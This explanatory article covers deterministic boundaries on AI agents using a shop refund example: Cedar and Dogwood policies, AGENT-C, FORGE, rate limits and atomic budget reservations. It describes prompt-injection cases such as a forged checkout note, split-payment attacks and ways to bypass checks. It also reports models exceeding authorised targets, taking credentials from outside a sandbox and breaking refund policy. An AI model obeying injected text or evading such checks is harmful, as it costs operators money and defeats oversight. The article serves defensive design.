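# Limits on what AI systems may do, enforced outside the model: value limits, confidence thresholds and permission inheritance

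## What is a boundary outside the model, and why have one?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as querying a database, sending an email, changing a file or paying out money. A boundary is a limit on those actions that software outside the model enforces, whatever the model outputs. A shop that lets an agent issue refunds might cap each refund at $500, send doubtful cases to an employee, and confine the agent to the orders of the customer it is serving. Little of this is specific to AI. Bank clerks have long worked under limits that a computer enforces, and the theory dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted computers that could keep secrets from some of their users. The theory is now being applied to agents because their behaviour is hard to predict and strangers can influence it by writing text that the model will read.

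### How an agent acts

A language model produces text. To let it act, a developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of the arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer's program picks up the request, runs the operation and sends the result back as text, and the model then writes either another tool call or a final answer. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation instead, but in every case it is run by software outside the model.

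Suppose an online shop's customer-service agent has two tools, one that looks up an order by its number and one that issues a refund, given an order number and an amount in dollars. A customer writes that the headphones from order 1042 arrived broken. The model writes a call to the lookup tool, and the shop's program returns a record showing that the order was for $50 headphones, delivered last week, along with whatever the customer typed in the "notes" box at checkout. The model then writes a call to the refund tool for $50 on order 1042. The money moves only when the refund service, an ordinary program with access to the shop's payment account, carries out the request.

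A boundary sits between those two events. The enforcement point is where software intercepts a proposed action and allows it, refuses it or passes it to a person (escalation). The policy is the set of explicit rules the software applies there. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) take the moment of the tool call as the basic unit for analysing an agent's security. In their account, the model is not an inherently trusted decision-maker, so something else has to evaluate each action it proposes. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) build the same division into a program for running agents, in which the model proposes actions and the host application authorises their execution.

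### How the agent might come to pay $5,000

Suppose the second call reads "amount 5000". An ordinary bug could cause this. If a software update makes the lookup tool return prices in cents, the $50 headphones are listed at 5000, and the model copies that number into the call.

Somebody could also cause this deliberately through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the model reads so that the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (which publishes its staff under partial names), gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. In the shop, a customer could type in the notes box that management has approved $5,000 in compensation for this order, and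 the lookup tool would pass that sentence to the model along with the delivery date.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any retrieved document as one stream of tokens, the word fragments it processes. There is no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and the rest as data. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) gives this as the root cause. It reports on a survey by the security organisation OWASP, which links prompt injection to six of its ten main categories of agent risk. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs an attacker's input as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending the database the command and the input separately, but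 he suspects that nothing equivalent will ever exist for language models.

### Four ways to stop the payment

The easiest limit to add is a line in the system prompt, such as "never refund more than the customer paid." This will usually work, but it depends on the model giving that line more weight than every competing line in its input, including the attacker's. It also doesn't prevent the cents bug, because a model that has just read a price of 5000 can refund 5000 and still be following the instruction.

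Developers train models on examples of attacks until the models mostly ignore injected instructions, and the results have improved quickly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's figures from July 2026. On one benchmark, a single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5. An attacker allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports a test of Opus 5 as a browser agent, in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios.

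Even if numbers like these keep falling, a shop still has reason to want a limit outside the model, partly because small success rates add up over many attempts. At 0.2% an attempt, a thousand hostile notes produce two successes on average, and at $5,000 each that is $10,000. Zero successes in 129 trials still leaves room for a higher rate, since an attack with a true success rate of 2.3% would fail all 129 times about one time in twenty ((1 − 0.023)^129 ≈ 0.05). That calculation also treats the scenarios as a fair sample of future attacks, when a real attacker will look for the ones nobody tested. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that OpenAI's own results (0.05% for attacks typed in by the user, 3.77% for instructions hidden in content the agent processes) count successful attempts in a test environment and do not give the probability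 of a breach in real use.

The difficulty is older than language models. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written with a panel of experts for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) discussed the "tiger teams" that organisations hired to break into their own computers. Anderson wrote that if such a team fails to break in, one can conclude only that the system's security is unknown.

Trained behaviour can also change from one model version to the next. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A shop relying on trained restraint therefore had a much weaker safeguard before the upgrade than after it. More training does not reliably help, either. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may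 be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes experiments in which agents retrained on the larger of two collections of successful attacks usually ended up easier to hijack, apparently because the larger collection held many rewordings of a few tricks. Behaviour in tests also may not carry over to real use. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being evaluated, and Anthropic said this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

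A filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that scans text entering or leaving the agent and blocks whatever looks like an attack. It only works if it recognises the attack, and David C is wary of lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. In the refund case, a filter on the agent's replies could also miss the attack, because the reply may be a harmless "your refund is on its way" while the 5000 is in the tool call. Filters also stop legitimate work. In the retraining experiments, one detection tool discarded every document it flagged, along with the data the agent needed, so under attack the agent seldom finished the user's task. Running outside the model is therefore not sufficient, because a filter still has to interpret language and will sometimes get it wrong.

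The fourth way is for the refund service to reject the call. Before paying an amount *a* on an order, the service looks up the price *p* that the customer paid and goes ahead only if

*a* ≤ 500 and *a* ≤ *p*.

For order 1042, the call fails both conditions whether the model misread a price, believed a forged note or had no discernible reason, because the comparison uses nothing the model read. The service must take *p* from the shop's own records, since a price supplied in the tool call would mean checking the model's number against another number from the model. Those records must also be right. If the service read the same faulty cents figure as the lookup tool, the second condition would pass (5000 ≤ 5000) and only the $500 cap would block the call. Finally, the model must have no way to reach the money that bypasses the check.

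### Brooker's box

*Agent Safety is a Box* makes the general argument for this fourth approach. Marc Brooker, who wrote it, is an engineer at Amazon Web Services, which sells a product of this kind, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but his argument doesn't depend on the product. People want agents because they are flexible and can get around obstacles that nobody foresaw. A safeguard that constrains what the model thinks works against that flexibility, and strong guarantees are hard to get that way. Brooker would instead put a box around the agent, a deterministic layer that limits which tools it can call and what it can do with them. He thinks good prompts are still worthwhile because they raise the success rate and lower the cost, but that they aren't enough for safety.

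In his cloud version, the agent runs in an isolated environment that can send network traffic only to a single gateway. The gateway holds the tools and applies the policy. His sample policy permits a call to the refund tool only when the amount is below $500. If the box limits each order to one refund, no larger than the purchase price, anyone can work out the most the agent could refund, without studying prompt injection.

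David C reaches a similar conclusion by considering an attacker. He argues that a designer should assume whoever controls the text can use the agent's tools directly, ask what the worst result would be, and concentrate on non-AI safeguards that constrain actions. If the remaining risk is still too great, he suggests, the job may not suit a language model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise points companies that deploy agents towards deterministic controls in the surrounding infrastructure. The other three methods are still useful. A well-trained model proposes fewer bad refunds, which matters a good deal for those under $500.

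### The principles from the 1970s

Anderson's panel faced a similar problem. The Air Force wanted to run secret and unclassified work on one shared computer, with users who did not all hold the same clearance. The panel assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run any program, whereas commercial designers had assumed a benign environment and built their controls to contain accidents. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

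One system of the time, the Honeywell 635 computer with its supervisor program GCOS III, failed these requirements. The computer confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program called on the supervisor for tasks such as input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that check suspended. The supervisor itself could not serve as the reference monitor because, with its supporting software, it ran to 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. A language model is even less suitable, because it has billions of parameters and the text it reads can change how it behaves, which comes close to tampering by design. The two comparisons in the refund service can meet all three requirements if engineers keep the surrounding code small.

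Two further principles come from Multics, an early time-sharing system. *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts that Jerome Saltzer drew five design principles from it in a 1974 article, which he expanded into a tutorial with Michael Schroeder the following year. Least privilege means giving each program and each user only the rights the job requires. The refund agent gets a tool for refunds and never the password to the payment account. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. For an agent, this means checking every action, including the tenth refund in a conversation and any retry after a network error. Surapani and colleagues contrast this with the common practice of giving an agent a broad credential at the start of a session and letting it do whatever the credential allows.

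### What has to be trusted

Anderson stated that the reference monitor depends on things it does not itself supply: reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. The refund service has dependencies too. Its code must be correct, and so must its policy, because the software will enforce a cap of $5000 even if somebody meant to type $500. The login system must identify the customer properly. The tools must do what they are supposed to do and nothing more, a condition Brooker adds in a footnote. Jin and colleagues say that their system offers no formal guarantee of safety and still needs securely built tools and careful policies.

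The agent must also have no way around the boundary. If it has a third tool that runs commands on a server, and the payment password sits in a file on that server, the agent can use the password to bypass the cap. Anthropic has tested whether models use such openings by placing them in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment) where most tasks were impossible without escaping. Its newest models took credentials or files from outside the sandbox far less often than models from earlier in 2026, but they still did so in some scenarios. A boundary is useful because it removes the need to trust the model to behave well.

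### Three kinds of boundary

A value limit caps a measurable quantity for one action or for many together, such as dollars per refund, records per query or emails per hour. A confidence threshold lets the system act automatically only when the estimated probability of being right is high enough. For example, the shop might pay a refund at once if the estimate is at least 0.95 and otherwise pass the request to an employee. Under permission inheritance, an agent gets its rights from the user, service or other agent it acts for, so an agent serving one customer cannot open another customer's orders.

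The three limits are not equally independent of the model. A cap doesn't rely on the model at all, because the service checks the amount in the tool call and then pays exactly that amount, so a false figure gains nothing. Inherited permissions depend on the user's identity, which the login system can supply. A confidence threshold needs an estimate of whether the action is right, and that estimate often comes from the model. If the forged note in the checkout box convinces the model that management approved the payment, it may well raise the score too. Ordinary software still compares the score with 0.95, but the score came from the model that the boundary was supposed to constrain. A score from a separate fraud-detection system avoids some of this problem. How reliable a model's own score is remains an empirical question.

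Even the most independent boundary only prevents certain actions. The $500 cap allows a $480 refund on a coat that arrived in perfect condition, and it will allow the next such refund too. The cap also doesn't limit what the agent tells customers. Without making a tool call, the agent can refuse a customer who deserves a refund, or tell one who doesn't that $5,000 is on its way.

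## How is an action checked before it takes effect?

The two comparisons in the refund service come in the middle of a longer procedure. Software first has to intercept the call, identify who is behind it and look up the order. After the comparisons, it has to act on the result and keep a record.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose the agent writes a call for a $50 refund on order 1042. The enforcement point then does six things:

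1. It receives the call before the refund service does, so no money has moved.
2. It identifies the customer and the agent from credentials that the login system issued, and ignores any name or role that appears in the conversation.
3. It looks up order 1042 in the shop's database and finds who bought it and for how much.
4. It evaluates the policy on the call and those facts.
5. It forwards the call to the refund service, refuses it with an error message, or holds it until an employee decides.
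6. It logs the call, the decision and the rule that produced it.

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, describe much the same loop for any program that calls tools, with or without a language model behind it. Written as a function, the check is

*d* = *f*(*t*, *x*, *s*),

where *t* is the tool's name, *x* the arguments in the call, and *s* the state of the system outside the model: who is logged in, what the database holds, what time it is and what the agent has already done. The decision *d* is allow, refuse or escalate. For a refund of *a* dollars on order *o*, with *p*(*o*) the price on record, the shop's rule could be:

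- allow if the customer owns *o*, 0 < *a* ≤ 500 and *a* ≤ *p*(*o*);
- escalate if the customer owns *o* and 500 < *a* ≤ *p*(*o*);
- refuse otherwise.

The $50 refund goes through. A $5,000 refund on the same order fails, because the customer paid only $50. A full refund on a $700 camera is sent to an employee. Refunds also have a lower bound of zero, because a refund of −$50 would satisfy both upper limits, and a carelessly written payment service might process it as a charge to the customer.

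Sigdel and Baral allow a fourth outcome, in which the enforcement point alters the call, for example by cleaning up an argument, and then lets it run. In their algorithm, the alteration comes after the decision, so the tool executes a call whose final form was never checked against the rules. Altering the call before evaluating it is safer.

### Facts the model must not supply

The check can take the order number and the amount from the model because they are part of the command. The price paid is a fact, so the check must look it up in the shop's database. Otherwise, a misled model could enter "amount 500, price 500" for the $50 headphones and pass the check.

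This distinction is easy to miss. Amazon Web Services sells an enforcement product for agents, and its article *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* includes a sample rule that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The rule reads that date from the arguments of the tool call, which come from the language model, according to the article. Unless other software fills in the date, a model that writes last Tuesday's date for a two-year-old order would get past the rule. The article's discount rule handles the customer's membership tier better, by taking it from the login token, which the model can't alter.

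### The refund rule in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language that AWS developed. AWS's product, AgentCore Policy, applies Cedar rules at a gateway, a server that tool calls pass through on their way to the tools. The part of the shop's rule that allows a refund looks like this:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
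  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway identifier>"
) when {
  context.input.order_owner == principal.id &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 500 &&
  context.input.amount <= context.input.price_paid
};
```

The opening lines specify who may make the call (any logged-in user), which tool they may call, and through which gateway. All four conditions after "when" must hold. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* builds a simpler version whose only condition is that the amount is below $1,000. It tests the rule by sending two requests straight to the gateway from a command line, without any model. The engine permits the $500 request and denies the $2,000 request.

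Two values in the shop's rule, the owner and the price, have to come from the database, but Cedar cannot query databases. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) handles this with an interceptor, a program the gateway runs before evaluating the rules. In the article's example, an insurance company's interceptor looks up where an employee is based and adds the location to the call's arguments. A Cedar rule then stops employees in the EU from opening individual claims. The shop's interceptor would add the owner and the price in the same way.

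According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a rule can refer only to arguments that the tool declares. The shop must therefore declare "price_paid" as an argument of the refund tool, which also lets the model fill it in. The check is reliable only if the interceptor overwrites that value every time.

When the engine is enforcing its rules, it blocks any action that no rule permits. If someone adds a tool that deletes customer accounts and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can't use it. A rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it, regardless of their order. This makes it easy to add an emergency stop, but the combined effect of the rules can surprise the people who wrote them. In one of AWS's examples, the first rule permits refunds below $100 for "Gold" customers, and the second forbids refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Each rule looks plausible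 alone, but together they leave Gold customers with no refunds, because the second forbids every refund the first permits.

Software can find such conflicts before anyone deploys the rules. Cedar has no loops and no memory, so an analysis tool can translate a set of rules into logical formulas and work out which requests they could allow. It can also compare two versions of a policy and detect when the new one permits more, which is useful when an added exception looks like a restriction.

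### Rules about what has already happened

Cedar evaluates one request at a time and gives identical requests identical answers. It can therefore enforce "no refund above $500" but not "no refund above $500 unless an employee approved it", because the approval is an earlier event. Cedar also returns only allow or deny, so the rule above denies the $700 camera refund even though the shop wanted to escalate it.

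AWS addressed this in the summer of 2026 with Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on an agent's past calls. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives a bank's version of the approval rule, which forbids a refund above $500 unless a separate approval tool returned "approved" for the same charge within the past 30 minutes. To escalate, the agent calls that tool, waits for a supervisor's answer and then tries the refund.

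The rule ties the approval to a charge but not to an amount, because the approval tool takes only a charge number. A supervisor who means to approve $600 therefore also approves $2,400 on the same charge, since the bank's only other limit on size is $2,500. AWS's other examples are stricter. In AWS's *Temporal policies*, an approval to sell shares counts only if it names the same stock and number of shares as the sale. A rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* limits each approval to one transfer by requiring that no transfer has completed since the approval arrived.

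The gateway keeps the record that these rules use. It stores a "request" event for each authorised call, a "response" event when the tool succeeds, and an "error" event when the policy denies the call or the tool fails. A rule that requires an earlier step should check for the "response" event, because a "request" event shows only that the agent tried. Running totals also come from this record.

InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's analysis tools don't work on rules about history, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. The record also covers only one session, so a new session starts with an empty record, and the caller chooses the session's identifier.

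### Order in time: AgentSpec and AGENT-C

Researchers were building such checks before the commercial products appeared. *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025) introduced AgentSpec, a language in which each rule has a trigger (the agent is about to make a payment), a condition (the amount exceeds a threshold) and a response (ask the user to confirm). A rule can also respond by having a language model reconsider the action, but then the outcome again depends on a model.

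*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AGENT-C, a system that focuses on the order of actions. Under one of its rules, a retail agent may look up an order only if it has already called a tool that finds a customer by email address, the tool found someone, and that person owns the order. AGENT-C keeps a list of every call so far with its result. When the model proposes a new call, AGENT-C provisionally adds it to the list, translates the list and the rules into logical formulas, and passes them to a solver, a program that determines whether the formulas can all be true together. If they can't, the call breaks a rule.

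With an open-weight model, AGENT-C can check a call as the model writes it, go back to a word that breaks a rule and have the model choose another. Companies that sell access to closed models don't expose the word-by-word probabilities this requires, so with those models AGENT-C discards the whole of a call that fails the check and asks for a new one. In both cases it stops after a set number of attempts.

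AGENT-C can also check the shop's records. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account, which was against store policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though the policy was in its system prompt. AGENT-C compared the refund's destination with the payment method on record and blocked the refund.

On retail and airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4% of the time without a safeguard, and GPT-5 did so 83.7% of the time. Both reached 100% with AGENT-C. They also completed slightly more tasks within the rules, with Sonnet rising from 71.8% to 75.2% and GPT-5 from 66.1% to 70.6%. Newer models have replaced both and probably break fewer rules without a safeguard. The open-weight models gained far more, rising from an average of 38% conformance with no safeguard to 100% with AGENT-C. They averaged 82% with AgentSpec and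 74% with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge the first.

The 100% figure measures conformance to the rules as Kamath and colleagues wrote them. The store's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. The formal rule accepts any destination whose name contains "gift_card", whoever owns the card. Unless the refund tool separately checks ownership, a refund to a stranger's gift card would count as conforming.

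### Chains of cause: FORGE

An earlier event may not have influenced a later one, particularly when several agents work at once. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which tracks possible influence rather than only the order of events. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, and draws an arrow from each event to any later event that may depend on it.

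The rules are in Datalog, a language for database queries that derives new facts from known ones. Three of them, where ":-" means "if", run as follows:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, so taint spreads along a chain of any length. A similar pair of rules spreads the "HasSecret" label from confidential files. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document that contains an injected instruction, opens a confidential internal file, and then tries to email an outsider. The email depends on both the document and the file, so it carries both labels and FORGE blocks it. FORGE would allow the email if it depended only on the document.

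When the agent proposes an action, FORGE finds the message that led to it and waits until the graph includes everything upstream of that message. It then gathers facts about the action, the authenticated user and the graph, and applies its rules to derive every conclusion that follows. If the conclusions include "Deny", FORGE blocks the action. If they include "Allow" but not "Deny", the action runs. If they include neither, the operator's chosen default applies. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that a denied action never executes, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts. The first condition is complete mediation, one of the 1970s principles.

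FORGE's graph tends to include too many dependencies, because it treats whatever a model writes as depending on every message in its input. Once the shop's agent has read a forged note, all its later calls in that conversation are tainted, including a refund that the customer plainly deserves. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under prompt injection, starting from a defence that repeats the user's request in the prompt. Adding FORGE's rules cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also cut the share of tasks that agents completed when not under attack from 83.7% to 62.5%. With a stricter information-flow policy, security was similar, but agents completed only 33.2% of those tasks.

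Access rules can have smaller drawbacks. When only prompts restricted them, a group of agents researching drug safety made 40 unauthorised queries of US Food and Drug Administration data over 15 trials. With FORGE, they made none and still produced correct answers in all 15 trials, though the trials took about 20% longer.

### Where to put the check

Limits can be enforced in the agent's own program, at a gateway, in the service that carries out the action, or beneath all of these at the level of system operations. The information available to the check and the ways to bypass it differ by location.

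A check that runs inside the agent's own program has the most context. FORGE and AGENT-C both run there because they need the sequence of messages and results. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes a simpler product of this kind, which reads rules from a text file and applies them before each tool call. However, an agent that can run commands on the same machine might edit the rules file or bypass the check by contacting the refund service directly. Palumbo and colleagues exclude from their guarantee any policy that lets the agent tamper with the monitor. The check must also be installed in each agent separately, so an agent whose developer forgets to install it runs without one.

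A gateway is separate from the agent and covers every agent whose calls pass through it. It has access to the tool's name, the arguments, the caller's identity and perhaps a record of earlier calls, but normally not the conversation or the shop's database. AWS argues that one central set of rules is easier to audit than checks scattered through the code of many tools. This argument is more persuasive for a company with hundreds of agents than for a shop with one refund tool. The gateway can't check calls that don't pass through it, so Brooker's design blocks all other network traffic.

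The service that carries out an action usually has the best data for checking it. The refund service holds the order, and it applies the same check to requests from the agent, the website and employees. In AWS's insurance example, the agent can turn a question into a database query. A rule at the gateway would have to determine from the query's text which claims it will return, whereas the data service filters out the rows that the user may not read, however broad the query. But the service usually can't determine what happened before a request, such as whether the agent verified the customer before asking for a refund. The main way to bypass the service's check is to reach the same money by another route, such as with a leaked payment password.

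At the lowest level, software controls operations such as opening a file or a network connection. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* presents a system in which scripts can access the computer only through operations that a Cedar policy authorises one at a time. An operating system can impose similar restrictions on ordinary programs. A check at this level can't distinguish a $50 refund from a $5,000 one, since both are connections to the same server. But it can block the agent's access to the payment password and to any server except the gateway, which prevents the agent from bypassing the other checks. The refund cap therefore fits naturally in the refund service, with system-level restrictions to protect it.

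### When the check cannot decide

Sometimes a check can't run properly because the database is down or the policy engine has crashed. The check fails closed if it then refuses the action and fails open if it lets the action through. The Strands toolkit lets the developer choose between "deny", "proceed" and the default, "throw", which raises an error in the agent's program. Failing closed is the obvious choice for refunds, because the customer only has to wait. The decision is harder for an agent that freezes stolen bank cards, because leaving a stolen card active also does harm.

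A check can also fail open without any error, depending on how the rule is phrased. If a fact is missing, a permitting rule that needs it doesn't match, and the engine refuses the call. A forbidding rule that needs it doesn't match either, so the call goes through if a broader rule permits it. AWS's insurance example has this flaw. Its interceptor assigns the location "UNKNOWN" to anyone it can't find, and a rule that forbids EU employees won't match "UNKNOWN", so an employee in Paris who is missing from the table could open individual claims. A rule permitting only employees with a known location outside the EU would refuse the call. FORGE has the same asymmetry, because an extra arrow in the graph causes needless blocking, while a missing one can let a leak through.

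Finally, an operator can accidentally leave enforcement switched off. AgentCore Policy has a mode that logs its decisions without blocking anything. AWS recommends starting in this mode to test new rules, but the $5,000 refund will go through until someone turns enforcement on.

### What the agent learns from a refusal

Most of these systems give the model a reason when they refuse an action. The Strands toolkit passes on the developer's explanation, FORGE returns structured feedback, and Sigdel and Baral add a hint about how to fix the call. A capable model can use this feedback. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on simulated customer service with three leading models from late 2025 and early 2026, all of which also had the rules in their prompts. Task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop.

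Sigdel and Baral's own experiment had the opposite result. Their strictest rules blocked 68% of the planted unsafe calls, but task success fell from 36% to 7%. Part of the fall is probably because they replayed recorded calls, so there was no model to read the hints and try something else.

Explaining a refusal also helps an attacker who is steering the agent. An attacker who reads "Refunds above $500 need approval" knows to ask for $499. In AgentCore Policy, the gateway even hides tools that the rules would always refuse, leaving them out when an agent requests the list of tools. For order 1042, the shop could reply that the refund exceeds the amount paid. An agent that made an honest mistake would then know to look up the price again, and the reply reveals nothing new to the customer, who already knows what the headphones cost.

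## How do value limits work, and why is a cap on each action not enough?

An attacker who gets one refund of $499 from the shop's agent can simply ask for another. The shop's rule doesn't prevent this, because it compares each refund only with the cap and with the price of the order. Ten refunds of $50 on order 1042 would all pass, and the customer would receive $500 for one pair of $50 headphones. To close this gap, the service has to add up. If *r*(*o*) is the amount the shop has already refunded on order *o*, it should require

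*r*(*o*) + *a* ≤ *p*(*o*).

The price paid for an order stays the same, but *r*(*o*) changes with every refund. The service therefore has to keep *r*(*o*) correct while several agents use it at once and while the outcome of some payments is still uncertain.

### Five kinds of value limit

A cap per action limits the size of one refund, order or transfer. A cap per period limits the total over an hour, a day or a month. A rate limit restricts how many actions the agent may take in a given time, whatever their size. A record count limits how many database rows, files or customers the agent's actions may affect. An automatic stop switches the agent off once losses reach a set figure, and the agent stays off until a person restarts it.

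The table gives example settings for the shop and the most that a fully hijacked agent could do under each.

| Limit | Example setting | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per action, *L* | $500 per refund | *nL* for *n* refunds: 100 refunds cost $50,000 |
| Total per period, *B* | $2,000 a day | $2,000 in any 24 hours with a rolling window; $4,000 within minutes if the total resets at midnight |
| Rate, with a cap *L* | 10 refunds an hour, $500 each | About $5,000 an hour, or $120,000 a day |
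| Record count | 100 customer records a day | 100 records a day, however many queries the agent makes |
| Automatic stop at loss *S* | $1,000 | $1,000 plus whatever the agent pays before the stop takes effect |

A cap protects the shop against one large mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point, but it puts no bound on *n*.

Rate limits often allow more actions than their stated rate. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) describes the token bucket, a common way to enforce them. Each user has a bucket that holds up to *C* tokens. An action removes one token, or several if it uses more resources, and the software adds tokens at a steady rate *ρ* until the bucket is full. Over a time *T*, a user can take at most *C* + *ρT* actions. If the shop's bucket holds ten tokens and refills at ten an hour, an agent that starts with a full bucket can issue 20 refunds in the first hour, or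 $10,000 at $500 each.

A total per period depends on when the period starts. If the shop's daily total resets at midnight, which is called a fixed window, the agent can refund $2,000 at 11:58 pm and another $2,000 at 12:02 am. Redis, which makes database software for this kind of counting, lists this double burst as a property of fixed windows in its comparison of rate limiters. A rolling window counts everything from the past 24 hours, so the refunds from 11:58 still count at 12:02, but the software has to store the time of each payment instead of a single running total.

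*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's gateway for language models, which more than 12,000 of the company's developers use. The gateway adds up each person's spending in fixed windows of a calendar day, week and month. Administrators must set the monthly cap above the weekly one and the weekly cap above the daily one. If someone spends two daily allowances around midnight, both usually count toward the same weekly cap. The weekly and monthly caps also limit slow losses, since $2,000 a day could otherwise become $60,000 in a month.

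An automatic stop depends on timely, accurate information about losses. A trading firm can calculate its losses within seconds, but a shop may not learn which refunds were undeserved until an employee reviews them overnight. If the stop is set at $1,000 in losses, the agent could start the day with $999 in known bad refunds and pay out another $2,000 in bad refunds before the next review.

Because these limits have different gaps, designers combine them. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents that spend cryptocurrency. Software runs eight checks on every transaction, including a cap per transaction, a budget, a minimum balance and a review of first payments. If a transaction fails any check, the agent's owner has to approve it.

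### A large payment in small pieces

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, tested what happens when an agent splits a payment that would exceed its limit. Several language models generated simulated money transfers under a daily limit. Some sequences split a large transfer into small ones, others tried to raise the limit, and the rest were legitimate. Rules that examined each transfer separately generally let the split payments through, because each piece was small enough. A language model acting as a judge stopped only some of the attacks. A check that kept a running total stopped every attack in their tests and let the legitimate transfers through.

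Wu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations of a mechanism rather than as a benchmark. The main result follows from arithmetic, because the limit applies to the running total, and dividing the money differently doesn't change that total. Blocking attempts to raise the limit required a separate rule that only a highly privileged user can change it.

The running total must also cover everything an attacker could split the payment across. A sample policy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the value of each action to what the agent has already spent in the session. That works only if the attacker can't open another session. Similarly, someone with 20 accounts could get around a total kept per customer.

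A daily limit of $2,000 for the whole shop caps each day's loss no matter how an attacker divides the requests. But an attacker who uses up the limit by ten in the morning leaves honest customers waiting for an employee for the rest of the day. The shop could reduce this problem by also limiting each customer to $500 per month, so that an attacker would need at least four accounts to use up the daily limit.

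### Two agents and the last $100

Suppose the shop has refunded $1,900 today, which leaves $100 under the $2,000 limit, and two agents are each handling an $80 refund. The software checks the first refund and approves it because it would bring the total to $1,980. Before paying it and updating the total, the software checks the second refund against the same $1,900 and approves that too. It then pays both, and the total reaches $2,060. With ten agents each handling an $80 refund, it could reach $2,700.

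Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this stale authorisation, because the software acts on a decision after the facts behind it have changed. An interceptor like the one in AWS's insurance example would not prevent this, because it looks up facts in advance. That works for an employee's location or the price of an order, which will almost certainly be the same a moment later, but a running total may have changed.

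In Peng and Wu's test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. When a program looked up the total and supplied it to Cedar with each request, about 80 transfers went through. A database's ordinary protection against conflicting changes may not prevent this, because transfers from different accounts look unrelated unless the software also treats each one as a change to the shared budget.

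The remedy is atomic reservation, in which the software checks the remaining money and sets the amount aside in one step that no other request can interrupt. In a database, one command can do this:

```
UPDATE daily_budget
SET reserved = reserved + 80
WHERE spent + reserved + 80 <= 2000;
```

The database lets only one request at a time change the row. The first request raises "reserved" to 80. For the second, the sum is 1,900 + 80 + 80 = 2,060, so the command changes nothing, and the service refuses or escalates the refund. When a payment succeeds, the service moves its $80 from "reserved" to "spent". When a payment definitely fails, the service cancels the reservation. Exactly 50 of Peng and Wu's transfers went through with reservations, and the same number did when the program checked and paid within a single database transaction.

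Processing every payment in the system one at a time would also be correct, but slower. With 10 milliseconds of work per transfer, Peng and Wu measured about 53 transfers a second under one global lock, and 86 when transfers waited only for others that drew on the same budget.

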